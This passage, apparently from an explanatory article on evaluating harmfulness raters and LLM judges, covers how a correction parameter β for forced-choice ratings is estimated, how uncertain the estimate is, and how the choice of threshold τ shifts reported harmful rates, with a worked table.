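Evaluators who already have forced-choice ratings can collect 100 to 200 additional ratings in both forced-choice and multi-label formats and use them to estimate β. If 70 of 100 raters choose "not harmful" and 21 of those 70 also tick "harmful" when they can select both, the estimate is 0.3. Evaluators can then convert the old ratings into estimated multi-label vectors and use those to compare the judges.

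A hundred pairs may be enough to choose a judge but too few to estimate a rate. In this example, the 95% confidence interval for β runs from about 0.19 to 0.41. The harmful rate of the 1,000 outputs jumps from 20% to 50% at a β of 0.23, which is inside that interval, so the evaluator could not tell which figure to report. With 200 pairs in the same proportions, the interval narrows to about 0.22 to 0.38, which still barely includes 0.23.

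The correction also makes stray votes more damaging. With β = 0.3, τ = 0.5 and three raters, a single "harmful" vote is enough to put an output over the threshold. Among outputs that only 5% of people call harmful, about 14% would pass the threshold by chance. With 10 raters, it takes three votes, and only about 1% of these outputs would pass.

A single β also fits clear cases badly. Estimating β separately for clear and contested outputs would be more realistic, but it would require more pairs.

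### Reporting a range and fixing the threshold

If new ratings are out of the question, Guerdan and colleagues suggest checking how the ranking of judges changes over a range of β. If the same judge comes first throughout, the missing response sets do not affect the choice. If not, the evaluator has to fall back on a measure that compares forced-choice distributions, and their advice on which one is inconsistent. Evaluators can treat a published rate the same way, much as Guerdan and colleagues proposed intervals for a model's performance in their 2024 workshop paper. For the 1,000 outputs, the harmful rate would be:

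| Threshold | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.3 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| τ = 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| τ = 0.7 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The two entries of 100% appear only because β reaches τ. The rest of the table shows how much an evaluator can change the reported figure by choosing τ. At a β of 0.2, a developer could report 20% by setting τ at 0.5, and a critic could report 50% by setting it at 0.3.

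Guerdan and colleagues regard this control as an advantage because the evaluator has to state how to treat contested items. Majority voting involves a similar choice, since it amounts to a τ of 0.5 with β at zero. But evaluators could abuse the control if they can see the results before choosing τ. They should fix τ in advance and explain their choice. For example, they might set a low threshold because missing a harmful output would have serious consequences. Kutsyk and Zieliński settled their rating protocol and guidelines before annotation began, and an evaluator could record τ in the same document.
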